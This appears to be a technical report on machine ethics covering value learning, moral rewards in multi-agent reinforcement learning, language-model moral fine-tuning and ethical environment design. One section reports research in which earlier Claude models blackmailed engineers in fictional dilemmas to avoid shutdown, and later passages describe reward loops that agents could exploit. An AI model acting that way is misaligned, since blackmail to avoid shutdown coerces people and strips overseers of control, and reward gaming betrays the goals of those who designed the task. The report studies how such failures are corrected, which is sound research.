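| Group | Travellers | Largest weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

Even the two most similar groups would disagree on about 43% of route pairs. The algorithm had no information about the trips' purpose, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of the sample. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

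The shared meanings are less well supported, because the travellers never said what they meant by comfort. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of pairs where these two conflicted, the definition didn't constrain how the network ranked comfort. The network reproduced all the definitions perfectly, but that doesn't show that travellers agree with them. With a single group, the algorithm put 99% of the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this lack of constraint may be the reason. "Comfort" may therefore partly stand for whatever else helped to predict the choices.

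Using readable weights also reduced accuracy. A reward model that ignored the three values predicted about 96% of choices, so the travellers' preferences were more complicated than a weighted sum of time, cost and comfort. Few people would call these three moral values. The experiment supports using the method to find groups, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would work for fairness or beneficence.

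In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) present a later version that handles sequences of actions. They ask people to compare whole episodes, both overall and on each value, and train a separate policy for each group. They prefer asking people to observing them because rewards learned from behaviour may distinguish only the best conduct from the rest, and because answering questions encourages people to reflect. They tested it in two synthetic environments.

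### Learning from demonstrators who disagree

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, produces one policy from several people's demonstrations. It first runs inverse reinforcement learning separately for each demonstrator to get one reward function per person. The agent then trains on a weighted sum of these functions, and another person sets the weights by answering questions.

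At the start, the agent treats every combination of weights as equally likely. From time to time it shows this person two of its recent episodes and asks which is better. It chooses a pair for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining combinations. It then updates the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model and continues training on the average of the weights that remain plausible.

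In one test of MORAL, six people were lost on a small grid and a fire extinguisher stood in a corner. The task reward counted the time that the agent spent at the extinguisher. The agent learned to help people from 50 demonstrations by another program. After 25 questions, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent 12 steps there. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it could also learn from the demonstrations and the task reward.

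In a larger test, one demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned floors, while both avoided breaking vases. A simulated judge that answered 25 questions could steer the agent towards most mixtures of delivering packages, helping and cleaning. Peschl and colleagues then removed the task reward and had the judge always prefer the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no weighting of the two learned rewards favoured breaking them.

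That prevents a hostile judge from overriding a norm on which all demonstrators agree, but it would protect a shared bad habit equally well. If both demonstrators had been shoplifters, even an honest judge could not have produced an agent that pays, because the judge can only choose weights for the rewards already learned. Peschl and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour. The judges and demonstrators in these tests were all programs. When 10% of the judge's answers were random, the agent matched the judge's priorities much less closely.

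### Combining several value systems

MORAL lets one person choose the compromise. When everyone should have a say, a formula can combine their value systems. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such formulas proposed by Lera-Leri and colleagues. Each formula measures how far a candidate value system is from each person's own, raises those distances to a power p, and selects the candidate with the smallest total. With p = 1, the formula minimizes the plain sum of the distances, which gives a utilitarian result. As p grows, large distances count for more. In the limit, p = ∞, only the largest distance counts, and the result is egalitarian.

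For example, three relatives might be deciding whether to put a camera in a frail patient's bathroom. They weight privacy at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and each gives the remaining weight to safety.

| Compromise | Weight of privacy | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (utilitarian) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| p = 2 (the average) | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| p = ∞ (egalitarian) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

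If the family installs the camera whenever safety outweighs privacy, it will do so under the utilitarian compromise but not the egalitarian one. Whoever sets p therefore decides whether the camera is installed. The formulas also differ in how much a person can gain by exaggerating. If the third relative claimed a weight of 1.0, the utilitarian result would stay at 0.30, but the egalitarian one would move to 0.60.

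None of the relatives holds a view close to the average of 0.47. For this reason, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues criticize the search for a single consensus and look for several agreements instead. Each agent states its value system and how far it is willing to move. Agents with similar views form links and gradually adjust towards each other, and a link lasts only while the result stays within both agents' limits. Agents resist change most on the values that matter most to them. In one example, two friends rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Raising the group's rating to 4 lowers the first friend's utility by 6.25 units and the second's by about 2.

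With limits of 0.1, the first two relatives could agree on 0.25, and the third would remain alone. On data from a public consultation and a European values survey, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher individual utility than with existing methods. Some gain is expected, because their utility measures closeness to a person's own value system and smaller groups have fewer differences to reconcile. Having several agreements suits services that can treat people differently, but the relatives share one bathroom and still have to make a joint decision about it.

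A group can also keep each person's weights as they are and combine people's satisfaction with each option. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) discuss two formulas for this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The generalised Gini function sorts people from least to most satisfied and gives the least satisfied the largest weight. Nash welfare multiplies the scores of all n people and takes the nth root. Suppose the relatives score the camera 9, 8 and 1, and a motion sensor 5, 5 and 5. The camera has the higher sum, 18 against 15, but the sensor has the higher Nash welfare, 5 against 4.2. The sensor also scores higher under the Gini function with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, by 5 to 4.7.

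Nash welfare also prevents anyone from changing the ranking by using a larger scale. If the third relative doubled both scores, the sensor would overtake the camera by 20 to 19 when the scores are summed, but the Nash ranking would stay the same. Large groups are harder to handle. According to Vamplew and colleagues, most algorithms that learn with several rewards are efficient for only a few, and most studies use two to four. Giving each value in Schwartz's theory its own reward would take ten rewards, and giving each person in a town one would take thousands.

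## Training agents on moral rewards

A designer who doesn't want an agent to copy people's choices can write a principle from moral philosophy as a formula and use it as the agent's reward in training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with utilitarianism, a rule against betraying cooperators, and two virtues. They call this reward intrinsic because the agent calculates it from its own ethical principle, and they call the game's payoffs extrinsic. In their experiments the intrinsic reward replaces the extrinsic one, so an agent's own payoff affects what it learns only if its formula includes that payoff.

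### The formulas in one round of the game

Let x be the agent's own payoff in a round and y its partner's.

| Agent | Moral reward |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | x + y |
| Rule-following | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (larger payoff − smaller payoff) / (x + y) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

Tennant and colleagues chose 5 for the penalty and the bonus because it is close to the largest payoffs in their games. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, agent A would earn the following rewards, assuming that B cooperated in the previous round:

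| A's move, B's move | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Rule-following | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

As before, the utilitarian agent does best by cooperating and the equality agent by making the same move as B. The kind agent also earns more by cooperating, whatever B does. The rule-following agent loses points if it defects here, but if B had defected in the previous round, its whole column would be 0, giving it no reason to prefer either move.

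### Pairs of learners

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated every pairing 100 times. The agents used Q-learning and could observe only the two moves of the previous round. They moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero. By the end of training in the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs behaved as follows:

| Pair | Behaviour at the end |
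|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | Both defect in every run |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect in every run |
| Selfish and utilitarian, rule-following or kind | The selfish agent exploits the other in every run |
| Any two of utilitarian, rule-following and kind | Both cooperate in every run |
| Equality and equality | Both defect in half of the runs |
| Equality and utilitarian, rule-following or kind | The equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

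An exploited agent gets 1 point a round, half what it would get by defecting back. The equality agent avoided this by defecting too, but it was a less reliable partner for the other moral agents and produced less equality than they did in all three games. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate.

The rule-following agent's losses are odd, because its rule allows it to defect against a defector. The learning procedure probably explains them. All of the agent's estimates start at 0. Cooperating always earns 0, and so does defecting after the partner has defected, so the two estimates stay tied. The agent may therefore cooperate with defectors because of how the code breaks ties, not because of its rule.

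Adding the agent's own payoff to its reward would break the tie. Against a steady defector, it would earn 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a steady cooperator, it would earn 4 − 5 = −1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. The agent would therefore cooperate with cooperators and protect itself from defectors. Tennant and colleagues suggest studying such mixtures of selfish and moral rewards as a way to make moral agents more robust.

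They also tried mixing two virtues, with half the weight on equality and half on kindness, after scaling the kindness bonus down to 1. The resulting agent behaved almost exactly like the kind one and was exploited in the same way, because against a steady defector it earns 0.7 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. Equality would need more than five-eighths of the weight for defecting to earn more.

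The other two games each remove one motive for defecting, leaving only greed in the Volunteer's Dilemma and only fear in the Stag Hunt. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 2, and two defectors get 1 each. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 5 each, a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1, and two defectors get 2 each. Selfish agents cooperated with utilitarian, rule-following and kind partners in over 40% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% in the Stag Hunt.

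Chance, rather than the moral partners, may explain much of this. Every partner moves at random early in training, and against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both earn an average reward of 3 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. A selfish agent could therefore settle on either move and fail to correct it later. Against a steady cooperator, it should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, since each choice earns a reward of 5 instead of 4. In both games, it did the opposite in about four runs out of ten.

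### Mixed populations

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations of 16 learners that chose their own partners. Besides the selfish agent and the four moral ones, they included four types with reversed rewards, such as an aggressive agent that earns 5 for every defection and an anti-utilitarian one that tries to minimize the total payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

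In every episode, each agent saw everyone's latest move, picked a partner and played one round. The payoffs were harsher than before, with 0 for an exploited cooperator and 1 each for two defectors. The researchers ran each population for 30,000 episodes and repeated this 20 times.

With a utilitarian or kind majority, about 70% of agents were cooperating by the end. With a rule-following majority, the figure was about 60%, although the rule-followers cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to choose aggressive and anti-utilitarian partners, who exploited them.

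This behaviour follows from the reward. Agents in this experiment kept exploring throughout by making a random move 5% of the time. About half of those moves were defections, so a rule-follower defected by accident in roughly 2.5% of its games. It lost 5 points for each accidental defection against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, or 0.125 points per game on average with such partners. It lost nothing if the partner had defected. Since the rule-follower's own payoff was not part of its reward, it learned to seek out defectors.

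Rule-followers earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, while their aggressive and anti-utilitarian partners did especially well. But the rule-followers earned high moral rewards, particularly when they were in the majority, so an engineer who monitored only the moral reward would have concluded that training had succeeded.

An equality-minded majority produced less cooperation than the other moral majorities, but it had the most influence on the selfish agent, which cooperated about 40% of the time. In the utilitarian population, the selfish agent cooperated only about 10% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time. One possible mechanism is that an equality agent does best by matching its partner's move but can base its choice only on the partner's last move. It may therefore be more likely to cooperate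 with a selfish agent that has just cooperated. Utilitarian agents cooperate with everyone, so they give a selfish partner less reason to start cooperating.

### Moral rewards for a language model

The same three researchers then used moral rewards to fine-tune Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma by writing its moves as text and received a reward for each one. For one version, the reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Another version lost points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

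In another experiment, the model first trained on its own payoffs until it learned a selfish strategy, then trained on a moral reward. It unlearned the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other matrix games, which are games fully described by a table of payoffs.

The researchers expected some transfer because a language model represents situations and actions in words, so it may apply a value learned in one setting to another. A table of Q-values can't do this because it has no entries for a new game. However, matrix games are much alike, so transfer between them may not extend to other kinds of tasks. The method also needs a payoff table that captures the morally relevant choices, and few of the tasks people give to language models come with one.

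*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how to train agents on moral preferences without trial and error. The researchers calculated the best moves in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce them. They did this separately for a selfish player and for *homo moralis*, a player type from behavioural economics that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. With the 3, 1, 4 and 2 payoffs above, and simultaneous moves, such a player cooperates if that weight exceeds one half. The calculated moves also depend on the player's beliefs about its opponent, which the researchers fixed in advance.

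### Whether moral training carries over

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has studied transfer between situations that differ much more than two matrix games do. Its earlier models sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time. The newsletter report *How Anthropic aligns its models* explains that the models had learned from human feedback on chat, which did not cover agents that use tools.

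Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to correct this in older Claude models. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in one comparison, training on answers that included ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same answers without it cut the rate only to 15%.

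In another training set, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. For instance, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Anthropic found that three million tokens (short pieces of text) of such advice improved the model as much as 84 million tokens of cases that resembled the test. The model's role in the advice cases differed from its role in the test, so it must have learned something more general than which actions to avoid in a test. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

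In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's "Interpretability team priorities update" that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the update, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow effects when they trained directly on test-like cases, and their best results show that some kinds of moral training transfer better than others. In related work, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did not test whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which they would need to do in an agent that keeps learning from task rewards after its moral training.

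### Acting morally or maximizing a score

An agent trained to be kind earns points for cooperating much as a chess program earns them for winning, which raises the question of whether it acts morally at all. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) takes its criteria for judging this from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common.

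They distinguish four main families of concepts. "Right" and "wrong" apply to actions and have no degrees, while "good" and "bad" come in degrees. A response can also be fitting or unfitting. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but donating the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes is not. The fourth family consists of reasons for and against an action.

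Knoks and Slavkovik treat a reward in reinforcement learning as an amount of goodness or badness, and a policy as right and fitting if it earns the most total reward. If the only reward is the task reward, "right" and "fitting" describe what serves the agent's self-interest. Morality is an independent standard that can conflict with self-interest, so it needs its own reward function. On this view, an agent's behaviour is moral if it belongs to a policy that maximizes the moral reward.

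The criterion excludes some systems that look moral. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent to avoid eating ghosts, using a reward learned from demonstrations. The reward mixed the game's goal with the moral one, giving points for clearing the board and penalties for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

Knoks and Slavkovik also criticize the "Cake or Death" example by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent does not know whether baking people a cake or killing them is the ethical choice. The agent learns to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik call the morality of this policy incidental because Abel and colleagues select it for its expected reward. This criticism seems harsh, since the only reward in the example is for making the ethical choice.

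Tennant and colleagues' moral agents would pass the test, because each has a separate moral reward and learns to maximize it. But the rule-follower that seeks out defectors would also pass, since its choice of partners maximizes its moral reward too. The test can show whether behaviour follows from a moral reward, but not whether the reward is badly written.

Knoks and Slavkovik also want agents to be able to justify their actions, and "it maximized the reward" is a weak justification. In their example, a person has promised to meet a friend for dinner but sees a child drowning. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise remains a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why the person should apologize afterwards. A single reward adds such reasons together, and the separate reasons can't be recovered from the sum. Using separate reward functions for different values, as in later work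 by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, preserves more of this information. However, that work ranks the values in a fixed order, whereas most philosophers think that the importance of a consideration can change with the situation.

### An architecture built on reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, puts the reasons in a separate component. In her test case, a robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people who have already fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them.

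The robot's reasoning unit contains default rules, which hold unless something more important overrides them. One rule obliges the robot to rescue anybody who is in the water, and another obliges it not to push anybody off the bridge. The rules can also have an order of priority for cases where the robot cannot meet both obligations.

Once the unit has derived an obligation, it activates a component to carry out that obligation. For a prohibition, the component can be a shield, which blocks any action that would violate the prohibition. For a rescue, it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to reach the person. When no obligation applies, the robot continues its delivery.

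The robot learns the rules from a moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If it ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule for this. The judge can correct the robot's priorities in the same way. In Dargasz's first tests, where another program played the judge, the prototype learned to derive its obligations and followed them.

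This design meets much of the demand for justification. The rescue network still maximizes a score, but the robot uses it because of a rule that people can read, and the reason given in the rule is that someone is drowning. The robot can apply the same rule on another bridge without relearning it.

An agent's reasons can be readable but still bad. Dargasz considers a robot that ranks rescue above the duty not to push, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another. She says this is arguably justifiable. But the person it pushes will also drown without a rescue, and a fixed priority between two rules ignores how likely the robot is to save either of them. Dargasz discusses the objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A utilitarian reward would include both people's chances of survival, but it would not record that the robot had pushed one of them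 in.

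## Designing environments in which moral behaviour pays

Dargasz's robot behaves well because its builders gave it a reasoning unit. When the agents in a system belong to different owners, nobody can be sure that every agent has one. The structural method avoids this problem by building an ethical environment, in which even an agent that seeks only to maximise its total reward gets the most by behaving morally. Rodríguez Soto takes this approach from mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that studies how to set the rules of auctions and markets so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants.

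### Dilemmas that agreement cannot solve

The method starts with the 2020 paper in which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced the public civility game. They borrowed a distinction from research on social dilemmas between strategic solutions, which assume selfish agents; motivational solutions, which assume agents that care about others to some degree; and structural solutions, which change the rules of the game. The moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues gave their agents are motivational.

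Both agents learn in this version of the game. The rubbish may start in front of either of them, and an agent that gets hit loses 3 points. Each can be civil and take the rubbish to a bin, or uncivil and push it out of the way at once. Their average returns, with the left agent's first, are:

| | Right agent civil | Right agent uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| **Left agent civil** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
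| **Left agent uncivil** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

Whatever the other agent does, being uncivil gives an agent a payoff 1.08 higher than being civil, so two selfish learners both become uncivil. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual incivility gives both agents a higher payoff than mutual civility. They would have no reason to agree on civility even if they could sign a binding contract, so the case for civility has to come from outside their payoffs.

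Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduce sequential moral dilemmas, a class of Markov games in which at least one Nash equilibrium violates the moral value, although some combination of policies would respect it. To solve such a dilemma, the designer adds penalties and bonuses until no equilibrium violates the value.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a test for whether the moral rewards are large enough. For each agent, the best civil policy must earn more under the other agent's least favourable behaviour than any uncivil policy earns under the most favourable. In this table, the moral rewards must make a difference of more than 2.01 to raise 4.37 above 6.38. A difference of just over 1.08 would be enough, but the stricter test needs only one comparison for each agent. They set both the penalty for hitting and the bonus for binning to 10 and note that infinitely many other values would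 work.

They then trained pairs of agents by Q-learning, 300 times for each set of rewards:

| Rewards | Average steps to the goal | Episodes in which an agent was hit | Episodes in which the rubbish ended in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Task and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Task, penalty and bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

Avoiding violence accounts for almost all of the lost time. Once the agents had learned not to hit each other, always taking the rubbish to the bin added only 0.03 steps on average.

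### Calculating the smallest sufficient weight

Values of 10 worked, but the designer could not know how much less would have been enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) calculate the smallest sufficient ethical weight for the game with one learner.

Every policy has a task return and a moral return, so it can be drawn as a point on a graph. Some policies have the highest total (task return plus w times moral return) for at least one positive ethical weight w. Together they form what researchers call the convex hull, the outer edge of the cloud of points. The calculation has three steps:

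1. Compute the convex hull.
2. Pick the two points on it with the highest moral returns.
3. Find the weight at which their totals are equal. Above that weight, the most moral policy is the best one.

As the weight grows, the best policy moves along the edge from corner to corner, and each corner has a higher moral return than the one before. The last switch is therefore always between the two corners with the highest moral return, so those two points are enough.

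In the civility game, the hull has three corners:

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish at once | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies tie when

0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w,

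which gives w = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. The same calculation for the first two gives 3.24 / 0.62, or about 5.2. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1, and an agent trained by Q-learning settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

Their description of this test misprints the weight as 0.71 instead of 7.1 and the moral return as 2.4 instead of 0.24. With a weight of 0.71, the unethical policy would score higher, by 4.3 to 0.8. The misprints probably come from an earlier version, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021), which used moral rewards of 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1. Multiplying the moral rewards by ten divides the necessary weight by ten, so a weight can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

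### Patience and narrow margins

The weight also depends on how patient the agent is. The returns in the table use a discount factor γ of 0.7, so reaching the goal on the fourth step is worth 4.67, on the fifth 2.27 and on the sixth 0.59. The figures for the regimented policy match those of an agent that half of the time throws the rubbish aside safely and arrives on the fifth step, and otherwise takes it to the bin and arrives on the sixth.

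Going to the bin therefore delays arrival by one step. The agent loses 1 point for the extra step and 20(1 − γ) because the 20 points for arriving come later. Since the bonus for binning is 1 and comes on the fifth step, the weight must exceed

1 + 20(1 − γ) = 21 − 20γ.

The weight must exceed 7 for the discount factor γ of 0.7 that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used, but 9 for a more impatient agent with a γ of 0.6. In an environment designed with a weight of 7.1, the impatient agent would still throw the rubbish aside whenever it could do so safely. The guarantee covers every learning algorithm that finds the best policy, but only for the discount factor the designer assumed.

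Even with the right discount factor, a weight of 7.1 leaves little room for error, because the ethical policy's total is 2.294 and the regimented policy's is 2.282. Q-learning can detect this difference on a tiny street, but a less exact method might not. A larger weight would widen the gap, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer the smallest weight that works because it keeps the environment close to the original. Their later papers add that very large weights can make agents disregard their own tasks. Still, a designer who is unsure of the agents' discount factor or how well they learn has good reason to go well above the minimum.

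### Why a sufficient weight exists

Some weight w on moral return is always large enough to make ethical behaviour optimal. Suppose an unethical policy's task return is higher than the best ethical policy's by a, and its moral return is lower by b. The ethical policy has the higher total once w exceeds a/b. A finite environment has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and at least one of them is optimal. One of the unethical policies among these has the largest a/b, and if w is above that number, the best ethical policy has a higher total than all of them.

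The argument holds only if b is greater than zero for every unethical policy. It therefore assumes, like the proof about the moral reward, that at least one policy breaks no norms and also collects the largest possible bonus. Philosophers call this assumption "ought implies can". If it fails, the agent may learn to break a norm however large the weight is.

The proof puts no limit on the weight. If an unethical policy gains a lot of task reward for a tiny loss of moral return, a/b can be very large.

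Computing the convex hull is the most computationally demanding step. For a hull with n policies, it takes on the order of n log n times as much work as finding the best policy for a single reward. The 2021 paper reduces this work by computing only the part of the hull that corresponds to positive ethical weights.

### From one learner to several

When several agents are learning, the most moral policy for one may depend on what the others do. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) call an agent's policy ethical if, given the others' policies, it breaks as few norms and earns as much bonus as possible. When every agent has such a policy, the agents are in an ethical equilibrium. The designer aims for a best-ethical equilibrium, in which each agent also earns as much task reward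 as it can without giving up moral reward.

The designer also wants this equilibrium to be dominant, meaning each agent's policy is its best choice whatever the others do. An agent can learn a dominant policy without predicting the others' behaviour, which largely removes the difficulty of several agents learning at once.

Dominance also lets the designer split the problem into single-agent ones:

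1. Give all agents but one an arbitrary fixed policy. Find the remaining agent's best policy, putting moral reward first and task reward second. Repeat this for every agent.
2. Combine these policies into the target equilibrium.
3. Hold all agents but one to their target policies and calculate the smallest sufficient weight for the remaining agent, as in the civility game. Repeat this for every agent.
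4. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

The arbitrary policies in step 1 cause no problems if each agent has a single policy that, whatever the others do, is morally best and earns the most task reward among the agent's ethical policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues make this their main condition. It suits moral tasks that one agent can complete alone, but many forms of cooperation don't meet it.

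Step 3 needs a further condition, because it calculates the weight for an agent whose neighbours already behave morally. That weight must also be enough when they don't. The table for the civility game suggests no problem, since incivility pays 1.08 more in both cases. The Stag Hunt is different. Suppose that agents play it for the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, and that each act of cooperation also earns one moral point:

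| Partner's move | Total for cooperating | Total for defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 5 + w | 4 | w is any positive number |
| Defects | 1 + w | 2 | w is greater than 1 |

Step 3 uses only the first row, so it might return a weight of 0.1. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium, but so would mutual defection, because an agent that cooperated with a defector would get 1.1 instead of 2.

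Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists even when this further condition fails, but their procedure isn't then guaranteed to find it. They also have no general test for the main condition, because checking whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is an open problem. Designers must therefore examine each game themselves.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

To demonstrate the method, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues changed a well-known game about gathering apples. Two agents move around a 3-by-4 grid. Apples grow in three cells, and each agent needs 10 apples to survive. When both step on the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. The moral value is beneficence, and the agents can act on it through a shared donation box, where either agent can leave or take apples.

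An agent loses 1 point of task reward for every step on which it has fewer than 10 apples, gains 1 for each apple it gathers, and loses 1 for each it donates. It gains 0.7 points of moral reward for donating when it has more than 10 apples and the box has room, and loses 1 for taking from the box when it already has enough.

A donation brings an immediate net gain only if 0.7w is greater than 1, so the weight w must exceed 1.43. The full calculation, which also accounts for later steps, gave a weight of 1.6 for the efficient agent and 2.6 for the other when the box held five apples. Both agents were therefore given a weight of 2.6. The method would also work with separate weights, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues considered it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good deed.

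They trained the agents for 60,000 episodes and then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each size of box:

| Rewards | Weight | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, efficient agent | Apples in box | Both survive | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Moral, box for 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Moral, box for 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
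| Moral, box for 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini index is 0 if both agents have the same number of apples and 1 if one agent has them all. With moral rewards, the efficient agent gathered enough for itself and then donated, and the less efficient agent took what it needed. Once it was safe, it donated too.

The survival figures are strong evidence that the incentives worked in this game. The improvement in equality is less impressive. The two agents ended up with a total of 43 apples with only task rewards and 27 with the largest box. Nearly all of the difference lay unused in the box. The less efficient agent even had fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest. Agents earn the moral reward for filling the box, whether or not anybody still needs the apples.

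### A loop in the reward

The same reward contains a trap. Suppose the box is full and both agents have more than enough. An agent can take an apple, which costs 1 moral point, and give it back on the next step, which earns 0.7. With the game's discount factor of 0.8, the loop earns

−1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44,

so it doesn't pay. But an agent that wanted the largest possible bonus for donating, and ignored the penalty, would repeat the loop forever. Strictly speaking, no policy in this game both respects the norm and collects the largest bonus, as the theory requires. The demonstration works anyway because the penalty is larger than the bonus.

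Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the size of the bonus doesn't matter, and that 2.34 points for a donation would lead to the same behaviour as 0.7. With 2.34, however, the loop earns

−1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87

moral points. Step 1 puts moral reward first, so it would select an agent that keeps taking apples and giving them back as the ethical ideal. After subtracting the task point that each donation costs, the loop would pay in the finished environment at any weight above about 0.92. Their theorem about scale is correct when its premise holds, but this game does not meet the premise.

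### Leaving the priority to the agents

Designers could also keep the two rewards separate and rely on agents to rank them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this with agents that learn with a fixed priority between the rewards. When the agents put moral reward first, both survived, although the efficient one had about five fewer apples at the end than in the designed environment. When they put task reward first, only the efficient agent survived.

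This supports designing the environment if the agents' owners choose the learning algorithm, because an owner has no reason to choose one that puts morality first. If the same people build the agents and the environment, they can put morality first in the algorithm themselves, and the advantage of designing the environment is mostly that learning from a single reward is simpler.

### A larger world without a guarantee

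The exact method works only in environments small enough to solve completely. Even on the 3-by-4 grid, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to simplify the agents' information about the number of apples, which cut the number of states from more than five million to 18,432. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact calculations with neural networks trained by trial and error.

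Their version of the game has five agents on a grid of 16 by 32 cells. Each agent sees only the 9 by 9 area around it and needs 15 apples to survive. Agents 3 and 5 are efficient, and the other three often lose the apples they try to pick. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train all the agents with a weight of 10, which is meant to be more than enough, and keep their policies as a reference.
2. Train them again with a weight of 0.
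3. For each agent, calculate the weight at which the latest policy and the reference have the same total. Take the largest result and add a little.
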